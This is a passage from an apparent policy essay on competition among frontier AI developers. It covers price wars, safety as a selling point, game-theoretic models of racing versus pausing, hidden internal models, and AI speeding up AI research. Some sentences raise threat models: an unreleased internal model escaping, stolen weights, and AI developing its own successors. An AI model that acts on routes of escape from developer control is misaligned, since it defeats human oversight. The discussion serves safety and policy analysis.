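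Later evidence is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, list supporting studies from France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, but also a negative relationship in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. (Griffith was also one of the authors of the 2005 study.)

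The British results count against the commodity argument. Industries whose firms were technologically close innovated more at every level of competition, and leading AI developers seem very similar to such firms. Aghion and colleagues also found wider gaps between leaders and followers where competition was fiercer, as their model predicts. If AI follows the same pattern, developers in a price war won't stay level for long.

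Falling prices make a lead more valuable by reducing what firms earn when they are level, while fast copying shortens the time a leader can profit from it. In the example above, a lead that lasts a year is worth 50 when competition is weak. Under fierce competition it is worth 90 a year, but if rivals copy it after four months, about the average delay Epoch AI found for open-weight models, the total is 30. The commodity argument therefore depends more on how fast rivals copy than on how far prices fall. In the extreme case, where developers publish every finding immediately, Gan finds that all of them would slow down.

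Copying can also keep a race going. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, easier copying makes firms that are level with their rivals try less hard, but it also helps laggards catch up sooner, and the industry's peak rate of innovation rises.

Developers trailing the leaders haven't given up so far. Big Technology counted new models from Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot within eight days in July 2026, all priced well below the leaders' models. Meta and SpaceX have other businesses to fund their models, so thin margins may discourage them less than they would a company that sells only models.

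### Safety as a selling point

When two models do a job equally well, a small difference in trust could decide the sale. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, believes buyers already care about safety. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* (2025), comparing publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing crash tests. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability".

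He also speaks of a "race to the top", in which a careful developer does well and its rivals copy its precautions to keep up. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the company in 2024 as betting that safety could be a winning strategy. Convergence might help this strategy succeed, because developers that quickly copy one another's features could copy safeguards too.

Some customers do choose on these grounds. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that clients in finance and health care had pushed his company toward Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. An engineering director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks told VentureBeat that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other suppliers. But such examples can't show how common the motive is, because companies that chose Claude for another reason have less cause to talk about safety.

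The best surveys of why companies switch models come from Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. In 2024, 46% of companies cited security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, 44% cited price and 42% cited performance, according to figures quoted by Willison (2024). The following year, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for the firm's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. This time 61% cited performance as a reason to switch suppliers, 36% cited price and only 22% cited security and compliance, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*.

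The drop from 46% to 22% may be partly due to wording, since "compliance" doesn't mean the same as "safety". Even the higher figure is weak evidence that companies care about catastrophic risk, because a company that ticks "security and safety" may only want its supplier to keep its data private. In a survey by the software company Dataiku, 55% of chief information officers had switched models at least once, mainly to save money.

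There are few clear cases of a developer losing business customers over safety. The best candidate is Grok, which faced an outcry over deepfake images early in 2026. Its downloads fell nearly 60% between January and May (Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*), but the drop came shortly after a surge. Wayt, in *Why xAI Has an Uphill Battle Selling Grok to Businesses*, attributes Grok's weak business sales to xAI's inexperience with large customers. In March, the payments company Shift4 decided to replace ChatGPT with Grok after xAI sent engineers to its offices (Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026)). The engineers' help seems to have mattered more to Shift4 than the scandal did.

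### Reliability and catastrophic risk

Much of what Anthropic's executives call safety is reliability. Kate Jensen, who heads its business in the Americas, said customers ask, "Does the model do what you asked it to do? Yes or no?" This kind of safety mostly protects the buyer rather than other people.

A catastrophe is different, because most of the losses would fall on other people. Suppose extra testing costs each of a developer's 300,000 business customers $5,000 a year, or $1.5 billion in total, and lowers the world's expected losses by $10 billion. The testing is well worth the money. But each customer's $5,000 lowers expected losses by only about $33,000, nearly all of them other people's, so a customer that considers only its own costs will choose the cheaper supplier.

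Some safeguards protect both customers and the public. A model that resists manipulation is less likely to reveal company secrets and less likely to help someone make a biological weapon, so a business that pays to protect its secrets also gets some protection against weapons misuse. The business has much less reason to pay for a slower development schedule, or for tests of models that the developer never sells.

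Buyers may also choose between equally good models on price before they consider trust. Kahn found most companies willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy, but warned that this could change as performance gaps narrow. Anthropic has kept its best models expensive, in what Axios calls a bet that developers "will pay extra for safety and precision". If developers won't, rivals will have little commercial reason to copy Anthropic's precautions.

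In June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for binding rules under which governments could block or reverse the release of dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)), so he doesn't rely on the market alone. Fortune (2025) also reported him saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder. That work would ease the pressure if safety reliably paid for itself.

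### The prize beyond today's market

Developers may care less about today's profits than about being first to build and control far more capable AI. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's product chief, told Kahn that the company would make products for particular professions only if they helped with a hard problem in general-purpose intelligence or sped up progress toward superhuman AI. A developer with that aim might keep racing even if its current models earned almost nothing.

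Nadella accepts that the commodity argument would fail if a single dominant model were in use everywhere and learned continuously from all the data. That would be "game, set, match," he said, as quoted by Windows Central. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden breakaway of this kind highly implausible. But developers who see only a 5% chance of lasting dominance could easily care more about that chance than about next year's margins.

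The usual reply is that developers still need billions from customers or investors to pay for training runs and data centers. If models sell for little more than they cost to run, and investors stop believing that a lead will be profitable, even a developer with no interest in profit will have to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects enough usage that the company won't need to be "a gigantically high-margin business" to afford training, but his plan still depends on customers paying more than the models cost to run.

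But a shortage of money wouldn't affect all developers equally. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and its large advertising business can support its borrowing. Falling margins could push OpenAI or Anthropic out of the race while Google carried on.

Thin margins could even make pulling far ahead of rivals more attractive, as in the escape-competition effect but with a much larger reward. Narayanan and Kapur think developers can avoid selling a commodity only by building products on top of their models or by gaining something close to a monopoly. A developer that can't build profitable products in time has to offer its investors the hope of a monopoly, and a decisive lead in capability is one way to get it.

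Some effort has shifted toward cheaper models. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released lower-cost models within hours of each other, and neither was a major step up in capability. Nolan suggests that the real contest may now be for everyday business customers. But OpenAI had released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so the cheaper models did not replace frontier development.

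## The view that evenly matched rivals can hold back together

Rival developers share a reason to avoid a disaster that would end all their profits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from a public exchange in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. If they meant it, evenly matched developers might hold back without any government forcing them to.

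Whether evenly matched rivals would hold back together depends on what a developer gains by pressing on while its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, so both press on although both would prefer to hold back together. In a trust dilemma, each does best when both hold back, and presses on only if it expects its rival to do so. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that nuclear arms races are prisoner's dilemmas but denies that the AI race is one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work that calls the race between states a trust dilemma, because racing makes both war and loss of control over AI more likely. A RAND model suggests instead that incentives will keep favoring acceleration.

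A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma can have very similar payoffs. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns illustrative payoffs to two countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other races. A country that races while the other pauses gets 3.2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If that last figure were 2.4, the game would be a trust dilemma, and neither country would want to break a pause that it trusted the other to keep.

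### A race with a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back on their own. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is its total progress so far, so a year at full speed adds 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

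The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. In the simplest version, the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant h, such as 3% a year. In other versions, the rate rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit is

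exp(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate b. Because a is larger than b, both firms earn more when both advance. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed a − b for their total discounted profits to be finite.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm following the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's behavior depends on its position. A follower always races until it catches up, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the frontier. A leader chooses how far to go before it stops and waits. Tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then move along it together at speed g. If they are a little above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up.

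Pacing doesn't require a follower to accept second place, and it also protects tied firms against a breakaway. If one of them speeds up, the other becomes a follower and races after it. Because each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the one that sped up starts a race without ever gaining a real lead.

### When pacing pays more than racing

Suppose two tied firms have just reached the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If they pace together, their profits grow at g(a − b) and they face no danger. Joint pacing is then worth

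1/(r − g(a − b))

in years of current profit. If they race together, their profits grow faster, at a − b, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. Joint racing is worth

1/(h + r − (a − b))

Pacing is worth more when h exceeds (1 − g)(a − b), the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. This condition does not depend on the discount rate.

With r = 0.10, a − b = 0.05 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit. Racing would be worth 20 years if it were safe, but only 10 if the hazard were 5% a year. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a hazard of 2.5% a year, which amounts to a 22% chance of disaster over ten years of racing.

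That cutoff is low because the example assumes slow growth. If a year of joint progress at full speed raised both firms' profits by about half (a − b = 0.4), the cutoff would be 20% a year. Leading AI developers are currently growing much faster than 5% a year, so a slowdown may serve their commercial interests only if they see a very serious danger. The model leaves out harm to other people. Developers who also cared about that harm would accept a slowdown at a lower hazard.

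Firms that have already passed the threshold face a harder choice, because pausing leaves them exposed to the danger until safety catches up. With the same numbers and a hazard of 3% a year, tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if the pause would last less than about 15 months. At 5% a year, they would accept a pause of up to four and a half years.

### Racing, pacing or either

These calculations show which outcome the two firms would pick if they could choose together. But each firm chooses alone, so the outcome has to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy.

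Slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. A firm that drops from full speed to g loses profit growth of (1 − g)a. It gets back (1 − g)b only if its rival slows down too, because the rival's progress then erodes its profits less. Slowing down against a rival that always races therefore pays only if h exceeds (1 − g)a. If a = 0.08, this second cutoff is 4% a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
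|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Yes | No |
| From 2.5% to 4% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 4% a year | No | Yes |

Below the first cutoff, a firm can do better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Above the second cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does. Stronger rivalry widens the middle range, which runs from 2.5% to 7.5% when a = 0.15 and b = 0.10.

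Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, since firms that pace have less growth to give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the original example, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 1.6%.

In the model, convergence could also help directly, because a leader that holds back at the threshold loses profits as its rival catches up, and it loses more the further behind the rival started. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.03, the formula for the leader's payoff implies that at a hazard of 2.6% a year the leader will wait only for a rival less than about five and a half months of full-speed work behind. At 3% it will wait for a rival up to 2.6 years behind, and at 4% or more it will wait for any rival. At hazards in the middle range, closing the gap can therefore turn a leader that would have raced into one that waits.

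In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead has the opposite effect, largely because each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers can change course every few months, though they can respond only to what they see their rivals do.

### Capabilities hidden until deployment

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress as it happens. In practice, a developer can train a model and use it internally for some time before outsiders know what it can do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. In this version, rivals observe only deployed capabilities, and only those earn profits or create danger.

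A firm can now secretly switch from pacing to racing for a time L before its rival finds out. By then the cheater has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can start racing too, but it can never catch up while both run at full speed, so the cheater keeps its extra profits until a disaster ends them.

In the middle range, pacing therefore works only if the lag is short enough. With a = 0.08, b = 0.03 and a hazard of 3% a year, the longest lag that still supports pacing is about five years, so secrecy hardly matters. At 2.6% a year, the limit falls to 11 months. With stronger rivalry (a = 0.30 and b = 0.25), a hazard of 3% allows a lag of only about six months. The length of the lag makes no difference outside the middle range, where pacing fails below the first cutoff and works above the second.

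A developer that promises to hold back could make the promise more believable by revealing its internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator work inside the company and track its research. This would benefit the developer too, because a rival that can see it holding back has less reason to race.

The assumption that hidden models create no danger is weak. An internal model could escape, or its weights could be stolen, before anyone outside knew it existed. A firm racing in secret would then endanger everyone immediately. That would give the firm more reason for caution, but its rival could not react before the danger began.

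### How far competitors go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* considers a starker choice, in which each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops, and can never restart. The danger comes from developing more capable technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and both keep earning profits from what they have built. But if only one stops, the other's progress prolongs the danger and erodes the first firm's profits.

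Fudenberg and Koh find a lower and an upper limit on how far the more advanced firm will go if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. It goes at least as far as a monopolist would, because in the model a rival's progress never weakens a firm's reasons to continue. It goes no further than a firm would if it believed its rival would make no further progress. That is the most optimistic belief a firm could have about its own prospects, so a firm that held it would keep going for a long time.

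Suppose both firms have reached this upper limit. If one stops, its technology really is frozen, so the other prefers to stop too. Each firm knows that the other would follow it immediately, so neither goes further. At this limit, the hazard equals the rate at which a firm's own progress would raise its profits.

A race with a limit can still be dangerous. In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing market. If the model's unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at 20% a year and rises by about half each year, and their formulas put the lower limit at 1.9 years and the upper limit at 3.5. The chance of a disaster is 44% by the lower limit and 78% by the upper one. In the equilibrium they plot for this case, both firms continue to the upper limit.

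### Slow detection

The upper limit holds only if firms quickly learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that the news arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing.

If the average delay is too long, a firm never gains by stopping first against a rival that keeps racing until it learns of the stop. Both firms may then race until a disaster happens, although there are still equilibria in which they stop. The limit on the delay depends on how dangerous racing is. In another example, a year of racing brings a 63% chance of disaster, so racing forever is worth only 1.2 years of current profit, while stopping together is worth ten. A firm then gains by stopping first as long as the average delay is under 15 years.

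If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, because the second firm gains a little ground before it learns that the first has stopped. As a result, the firms go past the upper limit, by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in detection.

### Trust, and why transparency can hurt before it helps

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or a type that races forever, and that neither knows which type the other is. A firm that races forever needn't be irrational in the everyday sense, since a developer that saw no danger would do the same.

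They find three zones of trust, where trust means the probability that a firm gives to its rival being rational. In the example above, with an average delay of two years, the zones are as follows:

- Below about 9%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together immediately or may race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
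- Above 17%, two rational firms might still race forever, but the probability is limited and falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust it is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low only because racing is so deadly in the example. If the hazard rate were 60% a year instead of 100%, the firms would race forever in every equilibrium unless trust exceeded 38%.

Rival firms can stop in two ways, and faster detection makes one easier and the other harder. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster detection helps here because a rational rival follows sooner. Alternatively, both can stop on an agreed date, but each is then tempted to keep going a little longer, until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation.

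Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, both race forever, because each would rather wait for confirmation than stop on the agreed date, but the news is too slow for either to risk stopping first. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent an agreement that slower monitoring would have allowed.

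This result applies only when trust is low. In the example, once trust is above about 12%, faster monitoring no longer creates a range in which racing is certain. Transparency therefore poses little risk to developers who already think their rivals would probably stop.

### More than two firms

Both papers model two firms, but the frontier has at least three developers and several close followers. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* does extend to more firms. Fudenberg and Koh explain in the August revision that each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and that each of the others can reason the same way until only one firm remains, which prefers to stop.

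That chain of reasoning holds only if every firm is rational and the others know it. If a developer thinks each of four rivals has an 80% chance of stopping when the others do, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all four stop is only 41%. One holdout at the frontier is enough for the danger to remain. A distant follower matters less at first, because its progress doesn't raise the danger until it reaches the frontier, but a long pause gives it time to catch up.

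In the basic model, the danger depends only on the most advanced technology. If each firm near the frontier instead adds its own risk, a firm that stops makes the race safer for those that continue. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage them to race for longer.

### Whether developers agree about the danger

The firms in these models know how dangerous the technology is, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they also know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Real developers don't have this information. Suppose the cutoff is 2.5% a year, and one developer estimates the hazard at 5% and another at 1%. The second would rather race, and once it does, the first has much less to gain by holding back. Joint pacing has to suit every firm, so the least worried developer can prevent it. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as shared evidence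 about capabilities could.

For rivals to hold back together, stopping must also reduce the danger. If the danger stays at the same level after development stops, a firm cannot escape it by stopping, so it weighs only the added danger from further progress against the gain. In the market-share example, this removes the upper limit, because the danger never grows fast enough to outweigh the gain from another step. A severe background risk also leaves firms with less future profit to protect, so a higher level of danger can prolong the race.

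Another strong assumption is that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure could be very expensive. But a developer that pauses training and keeps its staff and data centers could restart within weeks. If firms can restart, the upper limit no longer applies. The threat of restarting could support an earlier stop, but it could also keep a race going past that limit.

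### Whether safety improves during a pause

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do. But developers do much of the safety research with their own staff and chips. If firms that held back moved more staff and chips into safety, g would rise and pacing would become more attractive. If slower growth led them to cut safety budgets, or if researchers needed more capable models to make progress, g would fall. With a − b = 0.05, a drop in g from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the first cutoff from 2.5% to 4% a year.

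Gan models two countries that have paused AI development and allows their safety research to vary. In the main example, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

### Less time to answer a breach

The same model contains the strongest argument against relying on parity. During a pause, each country needs enough time to discover a secret advance by the other and restart its own program. In the main example, the follower begins six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because it progresses mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

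Meanwhile, both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. A secret program that starts later in the pause therefore moves faster, and one started after two years could let the follower catch up in 5.7 months. The less time the countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need to deter cheating. With Gan's illustrative costs, they stop being willing to pay for that monitoring once the response time falls below 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of the pause.

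When countries are more similar, they have less time from the start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no pause is sustainable at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring costs half as much, a response time of 3.45 months is enough, and a pause can begin.

When the two are also equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. How long a pause can last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If the cheater needs a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress, a pause cannot be sustained at all at the original cost. If it needs 12 months, the pause can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

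Gan's result and the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can both be true. A leader whose rival is close behind gives up less by waiting, so parity makes it more willing to pause. But parity also leaves it less time to react if the rival cheats. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly others would notice a breach and how much damage a short lead could do. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule. That breach is dangerous only if the follower can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

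## The view that public parity hides the leads that matter

Public rankings cover only released models. A developer can use an unreleased model for months before its rivals see it, including to help build the next one. On this view, developers could score the same on every public test while one of them has a growing private lead.

Different release habits could produce such a tie on their own. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B in the laboratory, but A holds each new model for four months before releasing it, while B releases after one. Customers can then buy a model that A finished four months ago or an equally good one that B finished last month, so public tests show a tie even though A is still three months ahead.

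### How a lead could feed itself

A better internal model writes code and runs experiments faster, so its developer discovers better training methods sooner. The developer uses those methods to train the next model, which is better at research, and the cycle repeats. A rival three months behind goes through the same cycle with a weaker model.

When AI makes researchers faster, overall AI progress speeds up by much less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If the two contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

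Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor when the number of chips is fixed, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research is faster. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now has to speed up researchers about tenfold to keep progress at twice its old rate.

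Estimates of the productivity multiplier needed to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five. Anthropic had argued that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which implies a multiplier near 40. A modest advantage in models could noticeably speed up a leader's research if the multiplier is five, but would hardly matter if it is 40.

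### When a three-month lead grows

Suppose the follower would need three months to reach the leader's current level at its present speed. The leader's research is 30% faster, which adds 0.3 months to the lead every month. But its methods also spread, and each month the follower closes 10% of the gap by copying them. A tenth of three months is 0.3 months, so the lead holds. In general,

next month's lead = lead + speed advantage − (share copied × lead)

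The table gives the lead after a year, in months of the follower's work at its original speed.

| Leader's speed advantage | 5% of gap copied each month | 10% copied | 20% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

With a fixed speed advantage, the lead eventually settles at a level where copying cancels out the advantage. The lead can grow without limit only if the advantage grows with it. If each month of lead makes the leader another 10% faster, a three-month lead again makes it 30% faster, but a six-month lead makes it 60% faster. The lead then grows without limit if the follower copies less than 10% of the gap each month.

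But the follower's research speeds up too. If it has the same chips and equally good researchers, it reaches each stage three months after the leader, even if it copies nothing. The difference in capability still grows. If AI doubles both developers' pace every year, a three-month lead represents twice as much progress as it did the year before. The lead time itself grows only if the leader has a lasting advantage, such as more chips.

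### The gap between internal and released models

OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra internally at least six weeks before releasing it. The company was running training experiments on Astra-class models by July 20, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), and released Astra to the public in September. According to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, in 2025 OpenAI held back for months a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition.

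Some models never reach the general public. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three that developers offered only to selected organizations in early 2026, including Claude Mythos. While Mythos was still unreleased, Anthropic described the model's ability to find and exploit hidden software flaws.

The best measurement of the gap between private and public models comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. It found an unreleased "Model 4", which Anthropic had finished training in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 174.5 for the public Claude Opus 5.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The 4.1-point difference is about two months of progress at two points a month, roughly the pace implied by Epoch AI's figures for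 open-weight models. A gap of this size could hide a small lead over OpenAI, but not a year's lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. That interpretation no longer fits once the internal models are included.

Public tests can also understate the gaps between released models. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on those with public data and eight to ten months behind on those with private data. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with four months on its general index. Neither comparison shows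 whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are further apart than their public scores suggest.

### How much of the research AI does

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, which fell short of full autonomy in every category.

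The rise is too large to dismiss, but Claude graded its own work, and the share of tasks automated doesn't measure how much progress the automation produces. If other work has to wait for the remaining tasks, automating a quarter of the work may save little time.

The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also reported a large increase in the amount of code, and Kwa examined that increase to estimate how much faster its researchers were working. If work other than coding takes half of a researcher's time and can't be sped up, even instant coding would only double the researcher's pace.

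Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

OpenAI measured how much its researchers used agents and how often the agents succeeded. It reported that by mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every day of human labor. An AI classifier judged success on tasks with a known outcome. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

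By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two companies' figures can't show which is ahead, because one company rates kinds of work and the other counts completed tasks.

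METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times on Anthropic's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

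The same calculation with all developers' models gave 1.4 times. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's evidence for a private speed-up at Anthropic is therefore much stronger than any evidence that Anthropic is speeding up more than OpenAI, which has had no comparable assessment.

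### Computing power

Developers need chips both to train models and to run the agents that do research. In Cotra's model, a developer with a quarter of its rival's chips for experiments needs four times as much research labor to make discoveries at the same rate. If AI could supply unlimited labor, chips would become the main constraint. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully develops its own successors and only computing power limits the pace.

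Developers with equally good models can also differ in how heavily their own staff use them. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. A company that can't spare that many chips for its staff would get less research from the same model.

More training compute can also produce a sudden lead. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether Mythos Preview jumped on Anthropic's index partly because it was larger than the earlier Opus models. If so, the jump may have been temporary. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the wider acceleration it found at Anthropic.

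Revenue affects who can buy chips. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth that uneven can quickly change which company has more computing power. But a developer can rent chips from a rival, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, so owning the most data centers doesn't guarantee a lasting lead.

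Outsiders know little about how developers divide their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this breakdown, and the company has released figures for one week in July. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

### How methods spread

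A researcher who changes employers can't legally take code or data but still remembers which ideas worked and which wasted months. Published papers spread methods more widely, though often after a delay. Even an announcement without technical details helps rivals, because they learn that a problem can be solved and that finding the solution is worth the computing power.

Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. It works best on released models, because outsiders can query them many times. Keeping a model internal therefore protects it from distillation, but does little to stop staff from leaving with what they know. Thieves could also steal an internal model's weights, which would immediately erase its developer's lead.

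Open-weight models lag by four months on average, which is indirect evidence that these channels, together with followers' own research, keep gaps short. Anthropic evidently believes that useful knowledge can spread through a written report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

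AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with exclusive access to a model that speeds up research has a strong reason to keep it to itself. If companies publish less and keep their best models internal for longer, copying will slow down just as AI speeds up research. This would move the race toward the lower left of the table above, where leads grow.

### The October 2026 refutations

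The best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are also close in private comes from theoretical computer science. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for more than two decades, held that any method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have copied OpenAI's published proof.

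If one company's internal models had been a year ahead in mathematics, it would probably have solved such a famous problem long before the other. The close timing is evidence against a very large private gap, at least in this kind of reasoning. It is much weaker evidence against a gap of two or three months, because OpenAI may have found its proof well before announcing it, and perhaps neither company had seriously tried the problem earlier.

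A single problem is also a crude test. Two models that both solve it may differ greatly on harder problems, just as two models that both score 99% on a saturated benchmark can. One model may have needed far more computing power to solve it. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check, whereas progress in AI research depends partly on choosing experiments and interpreting messy results. The refutations also don't show how close Google or the Chinese developers are.

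### What a hidden lead does to caution

A private lead gives a developer time for safety tests, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the developer has to know it is ahead to use that time, and it can't see its rivals' internal models any better than they can see its own. In the example of developers A and B, public scores show a tie, so A might rush out a model to protect a lead that is already safe.

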